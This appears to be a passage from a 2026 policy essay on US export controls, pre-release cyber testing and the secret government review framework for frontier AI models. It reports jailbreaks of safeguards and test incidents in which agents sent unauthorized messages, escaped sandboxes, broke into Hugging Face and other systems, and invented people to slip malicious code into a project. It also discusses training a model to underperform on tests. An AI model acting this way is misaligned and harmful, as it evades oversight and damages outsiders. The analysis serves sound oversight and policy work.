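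The regulations might instead apply to the models' outputs. They define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. A working exploit sent to a user abroad could therefore count as an export. If so, the safeguards matter legally because they determine which outputs leave the company. Rozenshtein concludes that this theory could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and their adequacy was the point in dispute. But the letter named the models and did not identify any controlled items that their outputs would help someone develop.

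Access is the hardest theory to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights or source code, and that the Bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might train its own model on a large number of answers, as in the distillation described earlier. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

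The Bureau had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

These arguments make the order legally doubtful, but Rozenshtein still called the authority plausible. On June 23 a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's developers in Canada could no longer use Fable 5.

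### How the controls ended

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped its license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. His letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

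This order of events makes more sense if safeguards include control over who the users are, not just classifiers, and if officials trusted a list of known organizations more than a filter. Such lists can also fail. A few weeks before the suspension, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic revoked that access without needing the threat.

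Fable 5 took longer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, a US official told Axios. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The old safeguards may have been strong in general but weak against Amazon's technique. Even so, it is odd for a government to suspend a product whose safeguards its own testers rate so highly.

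If the classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and 100 similar attempts from one account should be fairly easy to notice. The classifier therefore depends on this monitoring, which the 99% figure doesn't measure.

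Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter says Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reinstate the license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and provided no right to a hearing or an appeal.

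Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with those models' safeguards. Officials could then test both. But neither side said how a strong result for the safeguards would offset an alarming result for the model.

### Judging the product or the model

Suppose that a law does count safeguards. Let b be the share of harmful attempts that get past them, sₘ the success rate of the underlying model, and sₒ the success rate of the older model that takes over when the classifiers work. The product's success rate is then

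s = b × sₘ + (1 − b) × sₒ.

With the Firefox figures of 88.4% and 8.8%, a product whose classifiers miss 1% of attempts scores 9.6%. It would reach a threshold of 40% only if the classifiers missed about 39%. This reduction is the best argument for counting safeguards, because ordinary users, including most criminals, use the product with its safeguards in place. A developer that spends heavily on protecting the product has made it less dangerous. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. A law that gave no credit for such work would give developers less reason to do it.

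The value of b can change overnight. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, b may rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which raises the product's score from about 9% to about 88% with no change to the weights. The score falls again once the developer fixes the vulnerability. The law could therefore start applying to a company one day and stop applying by the following week.

Testing for longer doesn't remove this problem. CNAS describes a test of Anthropic's defenses, reported in January 2026, in which 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours produced no universal jailbreak. The earlier calculation for repeated failures puts the chance of success below about 0.0015% per attempt. But that limit applies only to the methods those testers used, and AISI developed a stronger one the next month.

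Counting safeguards would also change how developers and their competitors behave. A developer that could lose its market after one bypass would block more harmless requests to be safe, including requests from defenders. Anthropic's new classifier already interrupts more routine coding and debugging, and Moussouris complains of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Competitors would have a reason to look for bypasses and report them to officials, while developers would have a reason to discourage outsiders from looking. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a program for researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5, but it might not have done so if each valid report could have led to another suspension.

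A law that ignores safeguards avoids most of these problems. The model's status stays the same until someone retrains it, and officials don't have to predict whether a filter will hold. Judging the weights alone also makes sense for security, because a thief who copies them doesn't get the classifiers. And a developer can loosen its safeguards at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1.

The drawback is that such a law treats Fable 5 as if Anthropic had given the whole world Mythos 5. Treating the two alike is reasonable if the law only requires the developer to test the model, notify the government and protect the weights, since the developer has to do all of that for the weights anyway. But if the law bans release, it removes a product that may be no more dangerous than Opus 4.8.

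The better rule is therefore to use the model to decide whether the law applies, and the product to decide what the developer may release and to whom. The EU's Code of Practice already comes close to this. Under such a rule, both of Anthropic's models would have qualified without a jailbreak report. Amazon's finding would have mattered only for deciding whether Fable 5 could stay on general release while Anthropic fixed it.

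The release decision would still depend on the latest bypass of the safeguards, but officials could respond in steps, by asking for a fix or limiting some users' access, whereas a model either falls into a legal category or doesn't.

### Open weights

Regulators have little choice about whether to count safeguards when anyone can download the model. Anthropic lists four layers of protection: classifiers, access controls, safety training and monitoring of how people use the model after release. Only the safety training is in the weights. Someone who runs a downloaded copy doesn't have to install the classifiers, has no account that the developer can close and sends the developer no data to monitor. They can also weaken the safety training by fine-tuning the model. A regulator should therefore test an open-weight model with its refusals removed, because some users will soon have it in that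 form.

A developer could instead leave the dangerous skill out, for example by keeping exploits out of the training data. That changes the model itself, so the developer would get credit for it when the model is tested. The credit should be limited if others can cheaply train the skill back in, as the CyberFactory experiment suggests they sometimes can.

This makes the rule stricter for open-weight developers than for closed ones with the same model. Open-weight developers may reasonably complain that it favors companies like Anthropic, but the difference in treatment reflects a difference in control. Anthropic could retrain its classifier in two weeks and apply it to every user at once, while a developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies.

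### The jailbreak severity scale

If the seriousness of a bypass affects whether a product may stay on the market, officials need a way to rate it. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

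Testers score a jailbreak on four axes. CNAS proposed four axes of its own on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, and the two sets overlap considerably.

| Anthropic's axis | Low score | High score | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools or models | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Unlocks |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Universality |
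| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Partly diffusion |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | Diffusion |

The remaining CNAS axis is depth, or whether a jailbreak lasts for one reply, a conversation or an agent's long task. Anthropic has no direct equivalent. This omission matters because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can carry out much more of an attack than a model can in a single reply.

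Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, testers add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

Amazon's technique would rate very differently on the scale depending on whose account is right. Anthropic says weaker models gave the same outputs, in which case the capability gain is zero and the other axes don't matter. If Sacks is right that the technique made a cyber weapon operable, the gain is probably high, and the level depends on the other axes. Using the scale would have helped both sides see that they disagreed mainly about the capability gain, which can be measured. They would still have had to measure it and agree on whether to score only the outputs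 in the report or everything the technique could unlock.

As a legal test, the scale has several weaknesses. Capability gain is measured against the moving baseline discussed earlier, so a jailbreak can drop to CJS-0 because a competitor releases a better model. Adding the scores also treats unlike cases as equal, since a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on each. The discretion to raise a level deals with some of these cases, but it would prevent developers from predicting their legal position from the published rules.

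Discoverability creates a stranger problem because it depends on what people do after they find the jailbreak. A researcher who publishes a technique raises its severity, and a government could do the same by explaining in detail why it suspended a model. The scale also doesn't measure the harm that a fix or suspension does to defenders, which was the main complaint of the experts who wrote to Commerce.

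The CJS severity scale would work better as a guide to how officials should respond once a model is covered. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticizes the United States for having no proportionate remedies for such cases, and severity levels could be a basis for them. A law might require a developer to fix a CJS-1 jailbreak within a set time, limit the affected tasks to verified users at CJS-3, and allow suspension only at CJS-4. CNAS suggests a similar range of responses, from a patch to cutting off public access.

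CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. In a June 18 letter, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had made that kind of comparison (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The only detailed public results came from Anthropic.

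## When the test takes place

Amazon told the US government about its bypass of Claude Fable 5 two days after the model's release, and officials restricted the model the next day, when customers were already using it. An earlier test would have given officials more time, but Anthropic might still have been changing the model and its safeguards. Developers change a model throughout training and often after release, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

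### From forecast to general release

Before training starts, a developer can only forecast. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research of how long a cyber task the best models can complete, measured in human working time. That length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, and it reached about three hours with models from early 2026. For a model due a year later, the faster trend gives

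3 × 2^(12/5.7) ≈ 13 hours.

The slower trend gives 7 hours. The starting point is also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million. The faster trend gives 45 hours if it starts from 10.5. A forecast of 7 to 45 hours is precise enough for booking testers and building a secure place to run the model, but not for deciding whether the model will cross a legal threshold.

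During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. Testing a checkpoint from the end of pre-training can be very misleading about what the released model can do. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 differ only in post-training, so a test of their shared base model would have given the same result for both. Yet GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, while Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Different test setups may explain some of the gap.

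Later checkpoints are closer to the finished model and can also show changes in behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent each other messages without permission. OpenAI measured these increases only later, while investigating a break-in.

Test results for a near-final model apply to the product customers will get, because the weights are almost the same and testers can examine the safeguards too. But the developer has usually planned the launch by then, and any problem that requires more training will delay it.

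Many developers use a model internally before they sell it, and some train research models they never intend to sell. Internal use shows how a model behaves on long, real tasks, but also gives it access to real code and networks. A rule that requires testing before release may not apply during internal use, and it never applies to a model that stays inside the company.

Limited release shows what skilled outsiders can do with a model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. After general release, far more people use the model, and they try far more methods than any test team could. A developer can't recall published weights, so tests can inform the decision to release an open-weight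 model only if they take place before anyone can download it.

### The 30-day US review

Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask the government about a model still in development, then offer access to a covered model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the detailed framework by its August deadline. The White House had still not published it in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear.

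People who know about the private briefings say officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most.

Testing a late version gives officials results that apply to the product, and they don't have to test checkpoints that the developer will discard. But 30 days leaves little time to respond if the tests find a problem.

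Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the 30-day window comes before release to "other trusted partners", not before release to the public. If a developer releases its model to partners two months before releasing it to the public, officials have about three months before the public can use it. If the developer releases to both on the same day, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, officials have at most 30 days.

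The tests of Kimi K3 give an idea of what evaluators can do in that time. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published results on July 23, a week after the model's release. They called the results preliminary and said that the way Kimi K3 was hosted had limited which tests they could run. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models.

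Fuller assessments have taken longer. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in June, on July 17. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks. CAISI published its assessment of that model on September 17, 34 days after the announcement and about 20 days after the weights were due.

Developers also need time to fix what the testers find. Anthropic took roughly two weeks to train and check its new classifier in June. With a two-week fix, a one-week preliminary test would take 21 days in total, which fits into the 30-day US window, but a 34-day assessment would take 48. The total would still be 34 days if CAISI had started only when the weights were due. These figures include the time spent writing and approving each publication, so the testing may have been quicker. Even so, a thorough test and a substantial fix would probably not both fit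 into 30 days, though they would have fitted easily into 90.

Computer time is a smaller obstacle. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network, so twelve attempts would take 21 days one after another but about two days in parallel. Building good tests and working out why a model failed are slower. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so officials need to have the tests ready before a model arrives.

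A better arrangement would be to test mostly on late checkpoints and use the 30 days to confirm the results on the near-final model. The order's offer of early consultation would allow this, but the reported instruction to wait for launch-ready models discourages it.

### Harm during testing

Pre-release testing is meant to find dangers before they reach anyone outside the company. But in the summer of 2026, models acted on real systems during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI.

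The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had cut many of its agents off from the internet and from each other, but let them install software through an internal service. On May 12, during training, one agent used that service to leave a note for others. Within two weeks, an agent had used the service to reach the internet.

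An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a service outage in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. They repaired the service and restarted the cyber tests, and by July 8 the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

Some of these agents were taking the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym and looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, 68 days after the first note, and the company connected the two events the next day. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI isolated the model's weights and delayed training runs for its most advanced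 models.

Very hard tasks were one cause of the incident. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores.

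Nolan relays a report that the testing company Irregular mistakenly gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access when setting up an evaluation. The model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorized changes. Irregular said that the model hadn't escaped from a secure environment, and that the setup error was the same type as one Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

AISI deliberately gave the models it tested internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's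 maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included such actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left online. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task by the intended route, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

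AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI admits that in several cases a person's caution, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the attacks.

These incidents are a serious problem for laws that apply at release. The US review would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company did not plan to launch it. AEI, a Washington think tank, adds that the Hugging Face incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. During the US review, companies would reportedly have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit their own staff's access to it. That may reduce the danger for 30 days, but OpenAI's agents were already sending unauthorized messages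 during training. A law meant to prevent this kind of harm would need containment rules that apply from the start of agent training, whether or not the developer plans a release. Rep. Subramanyam's proposed addition to the FRONTIER Act would partly meet this need, because it addresses containment during testing.

### Realistic tests and secure ones

AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had no network controls on these tests. Since the classifiers were also off, he thought the agents' behavior was to be expected. His criticism is fair, and AISI largely accepts it, saying that it had judged the risk acceptable and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

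Cutting off the internet completely would make tests safer but less informative. An agent that can't download an ordinary tool may fail for that reason alone, and the result would underestimate what it could do for an attacker. A model can also more easily recognize a sealed network as a test. As a compromise, OpenAI blocked the internet but provided software through an internal service, which the agents used to get out. A safer version might give each agent its own fixed copy of the tools, with no connection to any shared system.

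Testers need tasks that current models can't solve, or the next model will saturate the benchmark. But agents seem more likely to break rules when they can't succeed by following them. AISI is adding checks that the intended solution works. Designers of a simulated network can check this by solving it themselves, but checking is harder for ExploitGym, where some tasks may have no known solution. For those tasks, testers could let the agent report that it is stuck and then stop the run.

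AISI is also building controls that allow only certain connections, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, recommends something similar. Alabi argues that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the agents each time they gained a new ability or tool. Such controls make tests less realistic, because testers can't be sure whether a blocked action would have worked, but this is a reasonable trade-off when the alternative is to let the agent try the action on an outsider's systems.

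### What changes after release

A model can become more useful to attackers without any change to its weights if someone builds a better scaffold or finds a use that the original testers didn't try. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August 2026, but the Firefox attacks described earlier became public only in October, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The paper showed that just loading a web page could let an attacker read files on the victim's computer.

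Falling prices matter too, because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, on short tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 per task, and V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, $1,000 buys 80 attempts with the older model and about 3,570 with the newer one. If each attempt on a harder task had a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of at least one success would rise from about 8% to 97%. Harder tasks would probably cost more per attempt, but a similar price ratio would have much the same effect.

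The largest change may come from other developers' open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

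| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

AISI in July and Epoch AI in October measured the lag of open-weight models differently, so the higher October figure doesn't necessarily mean that these models fell further behind. AISI counted the time from one model's release to another's. Epoch AI's newsletter compares today's best open-weight model with the closed models of six to seven months ago, so its figure seems to include the two months since GLM-5.3's release. The lag also depends on the skill tested. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym (84.5% against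 83.8%) but much lower on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%).

Because of this lag, regulators can treat a test of the best closed model as a rough forecast for open models. If the closed model can break into hospital networks today, a model that anyone can download may be able to do so in about half a year. Restricting the closed model gives defenders little more than that time, and safeguards may not give them longer. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

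### Events that should trigger a new test

Retesting a model every day would be wasteful, and a single test before release goes out of date within months. A sensible rule would require a new test after any of these events:

- **More training.** The developer trains the model further on coding, security or work as an agent, however little computing this takes.
- **More access.** The developer gives the model new tools, connects it to the internet, offers fine-tuning, or moves from selected partners to the public. Publishing the weights should require a full test with refusals removed.
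- **Weaker safeguards.** The developer loosens a filter, or someone finds a serious way around it. Here officials need to retest the product but not the underlying model.
- **Better results elsewhere.** An outside team gets a score well above the original one, or the cost of an attempt falls by a large factor such as ten.
- **Unexpected behavior.** An agent leaves its test environment, contacts other agents without permission or acts on a real system. The developer should stop the test and find the cause before restarting it.

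A time limit would catch gradual changes that none of these events covers. Six months would be a reasonable maximum, since Lyptus's estimate implies that the length of tasks the best models can complete slightly more than doubles in that time.

Most retests could start with a small evaluation such as AISI's 70 short tasks, which cost a few hundred dollars to run on a cheap model. Testers would need a longer evaluation only if the score had risen noticeably. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report again depends on the developer noticing a change, but a developer may not know that someone else has built a new scaffold or that another company has cut its prices, and it has little reason to look. A government institute would have to watch for those changes and run the tests itself. For an open-weight model, a bad result would come too late to stop the release, but hospitals and software makers could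 still use it to decide which flaws to fix first.

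## Who runs the test, and whether it can be secret

A regulator can rely on a test only if the tester had enough access to the model, and outsiders can't check the result unless someone publishes it. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models reach it. The order classifies only the benchmark, but the White House has also kept the rest of the process from the public.

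### How officials have carried out the order

Officials were reviewing models before they had finished writing the rules. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the government suspended Anthropic's models, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model the next day. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

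A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Firms they had not invited remained "in the dark about its contents", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

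The public knows about the criteria only through leaks. Nolan reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It is also unclear how these criteria fit with the NSA's cyber threshold. If a model has to meet all three criteria, it could drop out of the framework as its competitors improve, as it could under the EU's moving standard.

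Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that several administration officials will share the review and that the government will keep detailed logs of who has access to the models. The NSA has a central role. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

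That ambition fits badly with the apparent exclusion of open-weight models. Nolan notes that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a voluntary American review could not have bound those companies, and the NSA can download their models like anyone else. The exclusion matters more for American developers of open-weight models, who might agree to a review before publishing their weights. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

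### Whether the review is really voluntary

Secrecy would be easier to defend if the review were an ordinary business arrangement that a company could refuse. The order calls the review voluntary, and Just Security argues that the order had to do so because courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". It argues that the export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they resisted. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute similarly calls the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

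The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI waited 13 days between its preview and its public launch, although Altman had wanted to launch openly. The delay doesn't prove that the suspension made him agree, since OpenAI might have accepted a short wait anyway to keep good relations with a large customer. But OpenAI had just watched officials take a competitor's best models off the market, so it could hardly treat their request as optional. If developers feel obliged to follow the framework, it works much like a regulation, and governments normally publish regulations.

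### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, the main US law on access to government records. It sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) also asks for the names of participants, the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the legal authority for the program. It does not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

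The government produced 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release the most important records, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

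An index of the withheld records gives some idea of what exists. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records, totaling 60 pages:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, totaling 46 pages, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

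The messages run from June 25 to September 17. So officials were approving partners at least five weeks before they completed the framework, and they regarded at least one model as covered.

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security, which applies only to properly classified information. But in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified, adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Perhaps the official was mistaken, or the government classified some of it later. The government also relied on an exemption that protects legal advice and internal deliberation. Courts are generally less willing to accept that reason for a finished policy that an agency is applying than for a draft order. But the exemption also covers presidential communications, which may give the government a better argument.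 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by November 6.

### Reasons to keep the tasks secret

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, whether or not the framework should be. A developer that has the tasks can train its model to solve them, which inflates the score. If the law restricts highly capable models, the developer has more reason to lower the score than to inflate it.

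Suppose a model would solve 45 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, and the threshold is 40. A developer that knows the tasks can train the model to fail six of them, which lowers the score to 39 but leaves nearly all of the model's hacking skill intact. If the developer doesn't know the tasks, it has to lower the model's success rate on such tasks in general by about 13%, which reduces the model's actual capability and so roughly serves the purpose of the rule.

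Tasks can also reveal what the government knows. If the NSA builds a task around a flaw it has found in foreign military software and the task is published, that military could learn what to fix. A task based on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December would reveal a method that both companies are withholding. Even a list of which tasks each model solved could help an enemy choose which model to steal.

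Classifying the test tasks may not keep them secret, because the tester has to show them to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to read every prompt and command. A government that wants to protect its tasks needs a copy of the weights on its own machines, or a sealed environment that the developer cannot inspect. The secure storage that Axios describes could serve this purpose as well as protect the model from theft.

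The government says it is hiding the trusted partners' names because it took them from confidential customer lists. Publishing the names would also show thieves which organizations hold a powerful model. Neither reason would justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners.

### What secrecy costs

A developer cannot plan for a rule it has not seen. It may ask the government whether the rule covers its model, but by then it has paid for the training. The companies at the August briefing at least know the procedure, but a small company that was not there doesn't know how long to postpone its launch or whether its customers may use the model in the meantime.

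More than 25 groups from the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the groups argued secrecy entrenches the largest AI companies. Stan also writes that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, though Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended the August meeting.

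The size of this advantage is uncertain. Companies outside the framework also avoid its delays, which could help them catch up. But some of Nolan's sources worry that customers will prefer models they regard as "government-approved", and a company that doesn't know the criteria can't easily earn that approval.

A more serious problem is that secrecy can hide mistakes that make the designations wrong. AISI's Zero Energy test had a misconfigured router, and outsiders know about it only because AISI published the fault with the results. A classified benchmark will have faults too. If setup errors make 10% of its tasks impossible, a model that would solve 42% of working tasks scores only 37.8%, below a threshold of 40%. The NSA may find the errors itself, but outsiders can't point them out.

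The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA director both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, neither job has an outside check. Protect Democracy adds that safety researchers can't tell whether the review looks for the kind of escape that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, so they may duplicate the government's work or leave a gap they assume officials have covered.

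Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's, or holding back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Outsiders could check for such favoritism if the criteria and a list of decisions were public.

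### Public rules with hidden tasks

Hiding the tasks but not the procedure would keep most of the benefits of secrecy and avoid most of these drawbacks. Officials could therefore publish the framework and keep the benchmark classified, as Protect Democracy wants. They could also publish a description of the benchmark that covers the kinds of skill it tests, how many tasks it has, the token budget and tools that models get, whether safeguards are on, and how the agency checks for broken tasks. AISI already publishes much of this about its own private tests.

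Officials could also write 200 tasks of the same kind, publish 100 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. Developers could then estimate how their models would score, and researchers could look for faults in the published tasks that probably also occur in the hidden ones. A model that was not trained on the public tasks should score about the same on both halves. If it scores 70% on the public tasks and 45% on the hidden ones, it was very likely trained on the public ones. With 100 tasks in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so a smaller gap would be weak evidence. Officials would also need to replace the hidden tasks regularly, as they become easy or leak.

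Publishing the threshold is somewhat risky because developers will aim just below it. But if the tasks are hidden, they can do so reliably only by building a less capable model or by training it to hold back whenever it recognizes a hacking test. Such training is deliberate cheating, and testers can look for it by fine-tuning the model, as described earlier.

None of this lets anyone outside the NSA see the hidden tasks. The Federation of American Scientists proposes independent assessors who already have security clearance. They would come from federally funded research and development centers, which work under long-term government contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't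 depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

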